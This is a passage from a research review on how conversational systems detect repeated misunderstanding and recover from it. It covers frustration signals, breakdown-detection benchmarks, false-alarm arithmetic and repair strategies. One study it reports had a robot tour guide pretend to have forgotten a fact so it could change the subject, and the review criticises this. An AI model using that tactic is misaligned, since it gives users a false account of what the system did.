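Users give many signs that something has gone wrong, but each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Move my train to the 13th", sent twice | The first message seemed not to send |
| Rephrasing | "Can you change the train home?" | The user has moved on to a second change |
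| Explicit correction | "No, make it the 14th" | The user has changed their mind |
| Shorter message | "the RETURN" | The assistant asked a question that needs only two words |
| Anger | "This is ridiculous" | The user is angry about the fare |
| Request for a person | "Let me talk to someone" | The user wanted a person from the start |

Comparing a user's message with the one before it can help a system tell that it is failing to understand. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, received one, and answered "SHORTER". The user had typed the first request in capitals too, so the change was in the message's length and content. A program seeing only the second message might take the capitals for shouting.

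Saito and colleagues tested programs that flag unusual messages. The best one scored 20.0 percent when given only the user's latest message and 32.8 percent when also given the previous one. The score is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct. Random guessing would score 17.8 percent, so even the better result is modest. The previous message seemed to help most with short complaints, which averaged about 10 words, compared with about 28 for complaints the program caught either way.

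Tone of voice may not give a spoken system an earlier warning. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight language models that take audio directly. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words also expressed it. In the two models whose internals could be inspected, traces of the mild frustration appeared early in processing and faded before the answer. The mildly frustrated voices were synthetic, and real ones may be easier or harder to detect.

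### When the system repeats itself

A system can check its own side of the conversation much more easily than the user's, because it has an exact record of its replies. Ordinary code can detect a repeated question or apology. This check is useful because the MIRAGE-Bench results suggest that models are poor at getting out of loops on their own.

A check for loops should compare the system's actions and their details, such as "change outward journey, 13th", because comparing only the text would miss a loop in which the wording varies. The assistant in the train booking could write a new apology each time and still send the booking service the same instruction. The check should also ignore harmless repetition, such as a warning that a bank may have to read out before every payment, or a departure time that a user asks to hear again.

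This check still misses an assistant that tries something different each time but keeps the same wrong belief, because no instruction repeats. Identifying the wrong belief takes a diagnosis like the one Morosini and colleagues propose.

### The breakdown detection challenges

Much of the research on this problem concerns single replies. In breakdown detection, a program reads a conversation up to the system's latest reply and judges whether that reply makes it hard for the user to continue. *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, by Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues, gives an example from casual chat. The system says that it's nice to go shopping alone, and two turns later it contradicts itself by saying that it's fun to go shopping with somebody, which leaves the user with little to say.

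Higashinaka and colleagues ran the first shared challenge in October 2015, using Japanese text chats. Thirty members of the public labelled each system reply as "not a breakdown", "possible breakdown" or "breakdown". They often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, or 0.27 with the two breakdown labels merged. On an earlier set of chats, where two or three annotators labelled most replies, the merged figure was 0.40. Higashinaka and colleagues suggest that those annotators agreed more because they were researchers with some idea of how such systems behave.

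The organisers scored the six teams partly on precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of breakdowns that the program finds), which the F-score combines as their harmonic mean. The best F-score was 0.468 for definite breakdowns and 0.798 when possible breakdowns counted as well. About 63 percent of the annotators' labels marked a definite or possible breakdown. If the same share of replies counted as breakdowns, a program that flagged every reply would score 0.77, nearly as high as the best score of 0.798.

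The ranking also depended on the measure used. When one team's program flagged a breakdown, it was right 93 percent of the time, but it found only 14 percent of the breakdowns, for an F-score of 0.24. Yet the same program did best at predicting how the annotators' votes would divide. After the third challenge, Tsunomori, Higashinaka and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Selection of Evaluation Metrics for Dialogue Breakdown Detection* that uncertainty over which measures to use was hindering progress in the field.

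### Do language models detect breakdowns better?

Language models have raised the scores, though it is hard to tell by how much. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, tested several on data from the fifth challenge, with the two breakdown labels merged. The best reached 85.5 percent accuracy in English and 89.0 percent in Japanese, compared with 77.9 and 76.7 percent for the previous best system. Those top results came from a random tenth of the data, because the prompts were expensive to run. On the full English set, the best result was 84.0 percent.

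In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of conversational error types and got 66.9 percent accuracy on the same challenge's English data, compared with up to 83.5 percent in Ghassel and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o. The prompts differed, and the result may be very sensitive to them. Mayr and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that about 65 percent of the English replies were breakdowns, so flagging every reply would have been almost as accurate as their detector. They warn that their result isn't directly comparable with the earlier record, because that record comes from a test that kept the two breakdown labels separate.

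Ghassel and colleagues also used BETOLD, a set of 13,524 appointment-booking phone calls, which are closer to the train example. In a third of them, the caller hung up late in the call or was put through to a person. GPT-4o had the best result, predicting the outcome correctly in 77.7 percent of cases, but always predicting success would have been right about 67 percent of the time. To protect callers' privacy, the data included only the purpose and details of each turn, not the words, so many of the clues were missing.

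### Frustration in a working booking system

In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) studied a commercial system that books appointments and directs callers to the right department. They collected 555 conversations from one week, and three of their experts judged whether each user was frustrated. Agreement among the experts was only moderate, at 0.48 on the scale used in the breakdown challenge.

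| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| List of insults and angry words, already in use | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment analysis of the last message | 51% | 58% |
| Classifier using breakdown-detection features | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 74% | 96% |

The word list raised no false alarms, but it missed nearly all the frustrated users because most of them didn't swear. Instead, they repeated a request or kept turning down times they had already said were impossible. One user could come only after 6 p.m. because of work, and the system offered the next free slot. Real users repeated themselves in about 8 percent of their messages, compared with 2 percent in a research dataset in which people followed instructions to play the users.

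GPT-4o did so well partly because it was given the whole conversation. When it was given only the last message, its score, averaged over frustrated and calm users, fell from 0.86 to 0.67. All the methods had trouble with long negotiations, in which a user might say "no" five times in a row without being frustrated. GPT-4o was also weak on conversations of up to three turns, which contained little evidence.

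In Saito and colleagues' later study of ChatGPT users, GPT-5.1 scored only about 26 percent on the measure where guessing scores 17.8 percent. The task was harder because GPT-5.1 saw one or two messages and had to detect dissatisfaction that the users themselves had reported. The experts who judged the booking calls could label only the frustration that users showed, so a detector that agrees with them may still miss users who hide their annoyance.

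### Has the user asked three times?

Frustration and repeated misunderstanding often occur together, but a user may be furious after one mistake or still polite after four. To detect repetition, a system has to count failed attempts at the same request, which means deciding whether two differently worded messages ask for the same thing.

Under an unusually precise rule for customer support in *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), the assistant should connect the user with a person if the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request counts, and so do complaints such as "that didn't work", because they show that the request is still open. A message doesn't count if it adds a condition, asks a separate question or gives information that changes the situation.

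A system can flag a repeated misunderstanding when a user makes the same request a third time, because at least two replies have failed by then. This rule doesn't consider why the request is still open, so it will also flag requests that the system refused or lacked the tools to carry out.

In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a user asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived. The user then sees on the tracking page that somebody signed for the parcel, and asks again. After questioning everyone at the address, the user asks a third time. Under the rule, these don't yet count as three of the same request, because the second message changed the problem from a late parcel to a disputed delivery. An early version of Mazza and Levi's program wrongly counted the second message as a repeat.

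New information makes the failure of earlier replies weaker evidence that the next one will fail, because those replies addressed a different situation. Mazza and Levi's rule leaves a message that adds new information out of the count. A designer could instead reset the count and treat that message as the first request of a new series. If a user asks twice, reports a new fact and asks again, the total is three under the original rule and two with a reset. But resetting for every new detail would be a mistake, because people often add details when they correct a misunderstanding, and a user who kept explaining might never reach three.

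In the train booking example, the user asks to move the train to the 13th, which counts as one. The assistant moves the outward train, and the user replies, "No, I meant the return ticket." If that reply counts, the total is two, and it reaches three when the assistant books another outward train and the user types "the RETURN". Under the rule, the assistant's next reply, the sixth turn, should connect the user with a person.

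The correction is a borderline case. It mentions the return ticket for the first time, so a strict reader could call it a new condition and leave it out of the count. The total would then be two, and the assistant would get another try. For detecting misunderstanding, counting the correction makes more sense, since the user has wanted the same thing all along and is pointing out a failure. If the user had instead discovered that the journey home was on a separate booking and supplied its number, resetting the count would be reasonable, because the reason for the earlier failures would no longer apply.

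Small models apply the rule badly. Mazza and Levi tested it on 286 conversations, half of which contained three or more requests of the same kind. Each model had to determine whether the assistant had passed the user to a person exactly when it should have. With the rule as the only instruction, GPT-5.4 nano was right 56 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 66 percent, not far above chance. GPT-5.5, reasoning at length, reached 89 percent. Mazza and Levi's method raised the two small models to 82 and 89 percent by turning the rule into a program that prompts a small model with narrower questions and combines the answers in code.

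### Why most alarms can be false

About a third of the conversations in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' sample involved a frustrated user, and half of the conversations in Mazza and Levi's test contained enough repetition to need a person. A system that usually works will have far fewer such conversations, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms will be false.

Let *b* be the share of conversations that are going badly, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

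*r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

GPT-4o caught 96 percent of the frustrated users and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the others. If a company ran it on 1,000 conversations, 50 of them with frustrated users, it would catch 48 of those and wrongly flag about 162 of the other 950. Only about 23 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 74 percent in the original sample. For half the alarms to be correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 17 to about 5 percent.

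Checking after every turn increases the chance of a false alarm. If a check has a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each turn, and the errors are independent, a ten-turn conversation without misunderstandings has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Which mistake costs more?

If the detector misses a failure, the user has to read another wrong reply and write another correction, and in the train booking may pay another fee. A false alarm interrupts someone who was doing fine. If the assistant has chosen the right train but then asks which one the user meant, the user may start to doubt a correct booking.

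Suppose that missing a failure costs the user *L*, an unnecessary interruption costs *I*, and an interruption always fixes a real failure. The system should step in when the chance of a real failure is above

*I* / (*I* + *L*)

If a loop wastes three minutes and a quick question takes 15 seconds, the threshold is about 8 percent. The alarms in the example are right 23 percent of the time, so asking is worthwhile even though most alarms are false. If the system instead transfers the user to a queue with a five-minute wait, the threshold rises to about 63 percent, and the same alarms are too inaccurate to justify the transfer.

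Ghassel and colleagues propose a way to further reduce the harm from false alarms. A small model checks each reply before the user sees it, and a larger model rewrites the ones that look wrong. A false alarm then causes only a short delay and some extra computing, as long as the rewritten reply is no worse. They estimate that this would cut running costs by 54 percent, since the larger model would run only when needed. But the check can catch only mistakes that are visible in the conversation, so it could miss "I've moved your outward train to the 13th", which looks like a good reply to the user's first message.

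### Users who leave without complaining

A rule that triggers only after three repeated requests will miss a user who gives up after the first wrong booking. That conversation looks short and calm. If the assistant wrote only "Your booking is up to date", the user may even have left satisfied.

Hanging up is one of the few signs that silent users leave, and BETOLD uses it to label failed calls. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues had people label their data instead, because a frustrated user may stay on the line and a satisfied one may hang up for an unrelated reason. Hanging up just after a booking is confirmed is usually weaker evidence of failure than hanging up halfway through one, although the system can confirm the wrong booking, as it did in the train example.

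Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones when studying whether a system can detect repeated misunderstanding. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with real users of a mental-health chatbot and found that language models without special training didn't reproduce real people's negative and resistant behaviour. A detector that works well on patient, talkative simulated users may therefore miss people who say little and leave.

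Some evidence of failure appears only after the conversation ends. A rail company could check whether users change the same booking on its website soon after leaving the chat, cancel the ticket they got through the chat, or return the next day with the same request. These signs would come too late to help in the original conversation, but the company could use them to estimate how many failures its live detector misses.

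## Which recovery moves work?

Once a system detects that it has failed to understand, it has to choose a response. The table shows the seven main moves, each with a line that could follow the user's last message in the train booking, "the RETURN".

| Move | What the assistant could write |
|---|---|
| Ask for a repeat | "Could you send that again?" |
| Ask for a rephrase | "Could you put that another way?" |
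| Confirm a guess | "Do you want to travel home on the 13th?" |
| Offer options | "Which should I move: the journey out, the journey home, or both?" |
| Say what was and wasn't understood | "I have the date and the cheapest fare, but I'm not sure which journey you mean." |
| Give help or examples | "You can write 'Change my train home' or 'Change my train out'." |
| Move on by another question | "How many nights will you be away?" |

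The last question works because each possible change gives a different answer. The user was going to travel out on the 10th and home on the 15th. Moving the journey home to the 13th leaves three nights away, while moving the outward journey to the 13th leaves two. The answer "three" therefore shows which train the user means, without anyone having to settle what "return ticket" means.

A system can also combine these moves or pass the conversation to a person. The best evidence on how they compare comes from a telephone system built two decades ago.

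### Ten responses, chosen at random

In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) studied RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving 13 conference rooms on a university campus. Forty-six people, mostly students and staff, each made up to ten reservations. For one group of callers, RoomLine picked one of ten responses at random whenever it got no usable interpretation of what the caller had said. The random choice prevented any response from being used only in easy cases.

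A response counted as a success if RoomLine correctly understood the caller's next turn. The table shows the success rates, with examples from a call in which RoomLine had asked whether the caller wanted a small or large room.

| RoomLine's response | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Moved on, for example by proposing a particular room | 64.4% |
| Summed up the search so far, explained the question and gave sample answers | 58.5% |
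| Gave sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Repeated the question | 49.2% |
| Explained the question and gave sample answers | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeated the question in a longer form | 37.7% |
| Said only that it wasn't sure it had understood | 35.7% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

RoomLine used each response only 46 to 90 times, so small differences between them mean little. Bohus and Rudnicky found no reliable differences among the top three or among the bottom four, but the middle three did better than the bottom four. The table lists three versions of giving sample answers, each a different length, and the medium-length version did worst of the three, probably by chance.

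Moving on may owe part of its lead to the experiment's design. RoomLine could move on only where the task had another route, and those may have been easier points in the call. The measure also favours moving on, because a "yes" to a proposed room is an easy answer that counts as a success even though RoomLine still lacks the room size the caller wanted. That may not matter to someone who just needs a room.

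The sample answers probably helped because callers couldn't guess which words RoomLine accepted. It accepted "cancel reservation" but not "erase reservation". About 30 percent of non-understandings came from wording like this or from requests RoomLine couldn't handle, including corrections such as "You got the wrong day!" Most of the rest were speech recognition errors.

Callers also didn't always do what RoomLine asked. Only 31 percent repeated themselves word for word when asked to repeat, and 64 percent rephrased when asked to rephrase. In this group, Bohus and Rudnicky found no reliable difference in how often the system understood repeated and rephrased utterances.

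### Matching the move to the cause

For the other group of callers, Bohus listened to the calls live, saw the recogniser's output, and had one or two seconds to pick from the same ten responses.

Non-native speakers of English completed 57.4 percent of their reservations when he chose the recovery moves, compared with 31.6 percent when RoomLine chose at random. Native speakers completed 85.2 percent either way. Only twelve non-native speakers took part, split between the two groups, so a few unusual callers could have greatly affected the result. Across all callers, RoomLine understood 50.1 percent of next turns with his choices and 46.5 percent with random ones, a small difference that could be due to chance.

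Asking the caller to repeat improved the most. Its success rate rose from 33.7 percent when moves were chosen at random, ninth of ten, to 53 percent when Bohus chose them, and he chose it more than any other. A repeat will probably get through if a door slammed while the caller was speaking, but not if the system doesn't recognize the caller's wording, such as "erase reservation". A ranking of moves only averages over these causes, so a system that can tell noise from unfamiliar wording should do better than one that always uses the top-ranked move.

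A program has less information than a person who can hear the call. Bohus and Rudnicky tried to predict each response's chance of success from what RoomLine knew at the time, such as the length of the caller's utterance and the noise level. For five of the ten responses, the predictions did better than assuming the more common outcome. When Bohus happened to choose the response that the predictions favoured, it succeeded 69.8 percent of the time. But they acknowledge that the cases where a person and a program agree may just be the easy ones.

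In 17 percent of non-understandings, RoomLine had interpreted the caller correctly but discarded the interpretation because its confidence score was too low. A confirmation question, which wasn't among the ten moves, would have settled most of these cases with a one-word answer. For example, the system could have asked, "Did you say a small room?"

### How people cope with garbled speech

An experiment first published in 2003 had already suggested that moving on might work. In *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, Gabriel Skantze describes putting people in the system's position. In each of eight pairs of Swedish speakers, a user had to find a department on a simulated campus and could see only the area around them. An operator had a full map but couldn't see where the user was or hear what they said. The operator read the output of a speech recogniser, which got about 42 percent of the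 words wrong, and answered through a device that distorted the operator's voice.

When the operators understood nothing of a message, they were about equally likely to signal the problem (for example, by asking the user to repeat), give another direction, or ask a new question about where the user was. Skantze concludes that the operators did not often signal non-understanding. They did so about a third of the time, which isn't rare but is far less often than most dialogue systems of the period did.

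In one exchange, the operator asked whether the user could see a wooden house. The user said "I pass the wooden house now", but the operator received "yes crossing address now". The operator then asked a new question, whether the user could see a restaurant sign, rather than asking the user to repeat the answer. A "yes" to either question would confirm the same guess about the user's position.

The operators understood at least part of the next message more often than usual after asking these new questions about position. Signalling the problem or giving another direction made no measurable difference. The replies to the new questions weren't shorter. Skantze's explanation is that a specific question leads people to use words the recogniser knows and helps the operator interpret a garbled reply.

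Asking for a repeat can fail when the recogniser hasn't been set up for the user's phrase. In one such case, the user said "that's right" and the operator saw "west with" on the screen. The operator asked for a repeat, the user said "that's right" again, and the screen showed "that there with".

Users rated their own performance on the task lower when the operator signalled more non-understandings. The number of non-understandings that actually occurred made no difference once Skantze controlled for the signalled ones and the time taken. In interviews, most users thought the operator had nearly always understood them. The operators chose when to signal, though, and may have done so when a conversation was already going badly.

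Users felt understood when they hadn't been, which isn't necessarily good. On the campus, a user sent the wrong way would soon notice that the landmarks didn't match, but someone with the wrong train ticket may not notice until the day of travel.

### A tour guide that changes the subject

Both of those systems had a task to finish, but *Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System* (Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander, 2012) tested moving on in a looser conversation, using software for a robot tour guide. The 58 participants talked to it on a laptop about three exhibits. If three questions passed without a real failure, the program deliberately discarded the recogniser's result, which kept the failure rate per question fairly steady.

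One group heard only requests to repeat the question. A second group got one way of moving on, and a third got a mixture. To move on, the system could offer more information about the exhibit, ask which of two aspects interested the visitor more, or pretend to have forgotten something, saying "I meant to add" before giving a fact about the artist. Each version asked the visitor to repeat the question when it ran out of material.

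People who got the mixture rated the communication better than people who were asked to repeat themselves, perhaps partly because they asked far fewer questions and so had fewer chances to run into a failure. They also rated it better than people who got a single way of moving on, but that comparison isn't quite fair, since a system with one alternative runs out of alternatives sooner and asks for repeats more often. The mixture scored higher than asking for a repeat on enjoyment and lack of frustration, but not significantly, and the groups' ratings of the system's intelligence and helpfulness didn't differ reliably. The paper's conclusion claims a benefit on all three sets of questions, which is more than its tests support.

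The tour guide could please visitors without answering them, because someone who asks what a sculpture represents may be happy to hear about the artist's life instead. Facts about the railway won't satisfy a traveller who wants to come home on the 13th. A booking system should also never pretend to have forgotten something, because that gives the user a false account of what it did.

### Why a new question can help

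In all three experiments, moving on meant that the conversation no longer depended on recognising the same difficult words. RoomLine proposed a room, the operators asked about another landmark, and the tour guide offered a choice of topics. Each gave the user something easier to answer, and the expected answers were few enough for a poor recogniser to tell apart.

A system can admit that it didn't understand and ask something new in the same turn, as in "I'm not sure which train you mean. How many nights will you be away?" Skantze's operators and the tour guide moved on without mentioning the failure, but RoomLine's example of moving on begins "Sorry, I didn't catch that." Moving on had the highest success rate of RoomLine's responses, and silence was the worst response.

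The new question has to address the problem. The user could easily answer "Would you like a window seat?" and the conversation would continue, but the assistant would still have the wrong train. Skantze notes that some tasks can't be completed without the missing detail. If the system needs a particular word, such as a surname, it may have to say that it didn't understand and ask again.

Moving on also carries a risk of turning a non-understanding into a misunderstanding. Bohus and Rudnicky estimated how each kind of failure was related to whether callers got their room. With *N* as the share of turns that RoomLine failed to interpret and *M* as the share it interpreted wrongly, their model is

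P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(5.28 − 7.41*N* − 16.62*M*))

When non-understandings and misunderstandings each have a 10 percent share, the predicted chance of success is about 95 percent. Raising non-understandings to 30 percent lowers it to 80 percent, but raising misunderstandings to 30 percent instead lowers it to 39 percent. Some callers were harder to understand in every way, so the model doesn't prove that misunderstandings caused the failures. Still, the difference is a reason not to silently assume an answer and move on.

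### What people say they prefer

Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, compared recovery moves by showing 203 online workers pairs of short text conversations and asking which chatbot they preferred. In one scenario, a bank customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a card. The chatbot then responds in one of eight ways, including repeating the opening prompt, confirming a guess, offering options, transferring the customer to a person, and pointing out which words caused the trouble.

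People preferred being offered options to each of the other seven recovery moves. They said that options were quick, needed little typing and made the chatbot seem more intelligent. Several liked having "none of the above" as a way out. Their second choice was a chatbot that marked the words it didn't know, which they said helped them to rephrase. But some thought a chatbot looked incompetent if it couldn't understand simple words.

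A chatbot that offers options points out the problem and leaves the user to settle it, much as a friend does by asking "Which journey?" The result is therefore less different from human conversation, where speakers mostly repair their own talk, than Ashktorab and colleagues suggested.

The experiment couldn't show whether offering options works, because every customer in the scenarios typed the same second message and the researchers decided in advance whether it would succeed. A real chatbot can offer four options and leave out the right one. *Break, Repair, Learn, Break Less* (Foosherian, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up by Følstad and colleagues that tested offering options in a customer-service chatbot. Suggesting alternatives when the chatbot was unsure significantly reduced its wrong answers, but had no major effect on how the conversations went or ended.

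Braggaar, Verhagen and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns*, compared the repair moves people prefer with those a company's chatbot used. They found breakdowns in 69 of 100 conversations between Dutch travellers and a public transport chatbot. Of the chatbot's 117 repair moves, 57 were offers to transfer the traveller to a colleague, 31 were requests to repeat or rephrase, and only 8 offered options.

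The researchers then showed 150 people screenshots of invented conversations in which a chatbot offered options, transferred the customer or asked the customer to repeat themselves. Of these people, 42 percent preferred options, 41 percent the transfer and 17 percent the request to repeat. People objected to the request to repeat because they might not be able to rephrase, or might have to do so endlessly. But their average satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly, at 5.73 out of 7 for the transfer, 5.61 for options and 5.51 for the request to repeat. They trusted the chatbot most when it transferred the customer, though this effect disappeared when the researchers took age into account.

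All the screenshots ended with the problem solved, which may explain why satisfaction hardly varied. A transfer also looks better in a screenshot than it would to someone waiting in a queue. Braggaar and colleagues suggest the company may have used so few options because developers have to check them whenever the chatbot changes, which makes them more work to maintain.

### When the system raises its own mistake

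A misunderstanding needs an extra step, because someone has to point it out. Cuadra, Li and colleagues (2021), in *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, tested what happens when the system does this itself. They had 101 university students give four requests to an Amazon Alexa device, reading from prompts on a screen. They asked the students to imagine that the device could see their reactions through a camera, but they had scripted everything it would say.

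In the first of four versions, the device handled every request correctly. In the second, it made a mistake on each request, such as playing heavy metal when the student asked for relaxing music, and did not follow up. In the third, it made the same mistakes but then asked a question such as "You don't seem pleased, did I get that wrong?" In the fourth, it handled every request correctly but still asked this kind of question.

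Afterwards the students rated how successful, efficient and frustrated they had felt. The researchers combined these ratings and reported the differences between groups as effect sizes. An effect size of 1 means that the group averages differ by about as much as individual ratings typically vary.

| Comparison | Effect on feeling successful |
|---|---|
| Asking about a real mistake, compared with leaving it | 2.30 higher |
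| Asking when nothing was wrong, compared with not asking | 0.89 lower |
| Making a mistake and fixing it, compared with making none | 1.44 lower |

Needless questions did some harm, but much less than unrepaired mistakes. Students found the device that asked needlessly after every request more anxious than any other version, though one called it only "slightly annoying". Cuadra and colleagues had expected people to prefer an assistant that fixed its mistakes to one that made none, but people preferred the faultless version.

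The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of asking. Students whose device left its mistakes alone did try to correct it, but when one said "I said Denice Johnson's house", the script had the device reply "Sorry, I didn't get that" and carry on. These students therefore never got what they had asked for, while those whose device asked about its mistakes got everything. This mixes the benefit of noticing a mistake with the benefit of accepting a correction. Separating the two would have required a version that waited for the student to object and then made the correction.

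The figures still give a rough threshold for asking. If the effect sizes are treated as measures of harm, a system should ask when the chance that it has made a mistake is above 0.89 / (0.89 + 2.30), or about 28 percent. The threshold should be higher if users can easily correct the system themselves, because leaving a mistake then does less harm. The experiment also didn't test detection errors, because the device wasn't actually reading students' faces. A real detector would sometimes miss the mistake and sometimes ask about the wrong one.

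### After the second failure

Most of these results don't separate repeated misunderstandings from single ones. RoomLine's success rates combine first, second and later failures in a row, so it's unclear whether moving on or giving examples still works the third time. If each attempt were independent, two requests to repeat would leave about 44 percent of callers still not understood. The true figure is probably higher, because Bohus and Rudnicky confirmed that errors in their calls tended to follow other errors.

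Ashktorab and colleagues provide some direct evidence, but only about preferences. In half of their scenarios, the customer's second attempt also failed. People ranked offering options first of the eight moves whether the second attempt succeeded or failed. They ranked transferring the customer to a person last when it succeeded and second when it failed. They also ranked the two simplest moves, repeating the prompt and just giving the most likely answer, lower after another failure. People seem to accept one attempt with a simple move if it works.

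*System and User Strategies to Repair Conversational Breakdowns of Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Alghamdi, Halvey and Nicol, 2024) cites a 2005 study of nine telephone systems by Bulyko and colleagues. Callers were significantly more frustrated when a system handled errors by repeating itself than when it used different words. This supports the rule against asking the same thing twice, at least for limiting frustration. It is less clear whether avoiding repetition also helps the system understand, since simply repeating the question was in the middle of RoomLine's table.

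In one of Skantze's examples, a human operator tried a different question after a second failure. The operator first asked "Do you have a brick building on your right?" and the user's "Yes I have" came through as "what heard". The operator repeated the question and got "what has", then asked what else the user could see. How to choose between moves as failures mount is a separate problem that one example can't settle.

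A system could also prevent the next failure by storing how the user resolved the last one. If the user types "the RETURN" and then picks "the journey home" from a list, the assistant could interpret "return" as "the journey home" for the rest of the conversation. When Foosherian and colleagues asked 26 factory workers who should do this learning, the workers were about equally happy to leave it to the system or share it, and less keen to do it all themselves.

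### What researchers have neglected

Alghamdi and colleagues searched for every study of repair in spoken systems up to August 2023 and found 36. They counted how many studies dealt with each kind of system move, and some dealt with several.

| Kind of move | Studies |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging the error, or ignoring it and carrying on | 15 |
| Asking the user to repeat, rephrase or add something | 13 |
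| Social behaviour, such as apologies and jokes | 9 |
| Offering solutions, such as options or sample phrases | 8 |
| Explaining what went wrong | 3 |
| Stating in advance what the system can and can't do | 0 |

The counts measure researchers' attention, not how well the moves work. Only three studies of spoken systems looked at explanations, even though research on human conversation suggests that a listener should identify the part that caused the trouble, and people in the chatbot study liked having the unknown words pointed out. One of the three used the message "I don't understand what you said. It is noisy around here", from which the user can at least tell that rephrasing won't help.

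Thirty of the 36 studies covered a single session, so they can't show whether users learn a system's habits or give up on it. In nearly half, a person operated a mock-up of the system, which gives good control over what the system does but removes the difficulty of detecting the failure.

### What carries over to language-model assistants

None of the systems in these experiments was a language-model assistant, and some of the reasons their recovery moves worked no longer apply. Sample answers helped RoomLine's callers find words the system could recognize. A language model can interpret "erase reservation" as easily as "cancel reservation", so teaching users the right phrase should matter less. In the Dutch transport conversations, the most common content problem was that travellers typed too much. The chatbot's advice to keep questions short is unhelpful when an assistant needs more detail.

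Help about what an assistant can do remains useful, because no rewording makes up for a missing tool.

Asking the user to repeat a message makes sense in speech, where noise may have covered a word. In text, the assistant already has the message, so repeating it adds no information. Asking the user to rephrase may add some, but the user has to guess what was wrong. Asking the user to confirm a guess, offering options, and asking a question that separates possible meanings all help more, because each shows the user the assistant's interpretation or tests it against another.

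All three moves can fail when the assistant misunderstands the user without detecting it. Most of RoomLine's failures avoided this problem because the system detected that it hadn't understood. An assistant that misinterprets a request as being about the outward train will base its options on that mistake, and might ask whether the user prefers the 9.15 or the 11.15 on the way out. The user then has to reject the whole list. Including an option such as "something else" helps, and so does building the list from the user's actual bookings, which include both the outward and return trains.

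In tests from 2025 and 2026, models did better when Laban and Hayashi repeated the whole request at the end, and when Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear request. Both results suggest that an assistant should restate the request as it now understands it, then work from that restatement instead of the full conversation. In the train booking, it might write, "You're travelling out on the 10th and want to come home on the 13th, as cheaply as possible. Is that right?"

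Morosini and colleagues' method goes further by estimating which part of the interpretation is wrong, but they tested it only with a simulated user, which never got tired or left. These tests measure whether the task eventually succeeds, which is a better standard than whether the system understood the next turn. But they don't compare the seven moves with real users, as the RoomLine experiment did with its ten. When an assistant has misunderstood someone twice, the evidence for asking a specific question instead of "Could you rephrase that?" comes from older systems, stated preferences and simulated conversations. That evidence mostly favors the specific question, though Følstad and colleagues' chatbot shows that a move can reduce wrong answers without changing the outcome much.

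## When should a system change course, start again or stop?

When a dialogue system fails to understand a user, it can repeat its last move, try a different one, start the task again, or stop and transfer the user to a person. The best choice depends partly on what it has already tried. Asking someone to repeat a sentence makes sense once, but if three repeats have failed, a fourth will probably fail too. It therefore helps to treat recovery as a sequence of decisions, because each failure changes the odds that the next attempt will work.

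In the train booking, the assistant has recorded three details: the outward journey, the 13th and the cheapest fare. Only the journey is wrong. The assistant will keep the mistake if it carries on as before, but starting again would also erase the correct date and fare.

### Choosing a move by its expected value

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes Quartet, an early version of this idea for spoken systems. Quartet distinguishes four kinds of failure, which resemble Clark and Brennan's ladder of listener states. The user may not be attending to the system, the system may not have caught the words, it may have misunderstood what the user wants, or the two may no longer be engaged in the same activity. Quartet estimates the probability of each from evidence such as the speech recogniser's confidence, whether the user is facing the camera, and the record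 of earlier repairs.

It then picks the move with the highest expected utility. This is the move's average value across the possible failures, weighted by how likely each failure is:

EU(move) = Σ P(failure) × U(move, failure)

The main repair moves are asking the user to repeat themselves, confirming a guess, and troubleshooting, which means pausing the task to deal with the conversation itself. For example, the system might suggest a different microphone or ask whether other people have come into the room. Troubleshooting can also mean ending the activity. The table gives each move an illustrative value from 0 to 10 for three of the failures.

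| Move | Words misheard | Request misunderstood | Conversation broken down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a repeat | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Confirm a guess | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Troubleshoot | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Suppose that after the user's first correction, the system estimates the chances of these failures at 20, 70 and 10 percent. Confirming a guess then has an expected value of 6.3, compared with 3.6 for troubleshooting and 2.3 for asking for a repeat. After three corrections, the chances might be 10, 30 and 60 percent. Troubleshooting would then have the highest expected value, at 5.5, compared with 3.3 for confirming and 1.1 for asking for a repeat.

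Paek and Horvitz describe the same pattern in Presenter, a prototype that changed PowerPoint slides on spoken command. In their example, a user keeps correcting Presenter, although the system recognises the words with high confidence. After the first correction, the most likely explanation is that Presenter misunderstood the request, so it asks the user to confirm its best guess. Each further correction in clearly recognised speech makes mishearing less likely, so asking the user to repeat themselves becomes less useful. After the third turn, troubleshooting becomes the best action. If that also fails, Presenter can only apologise and stop.

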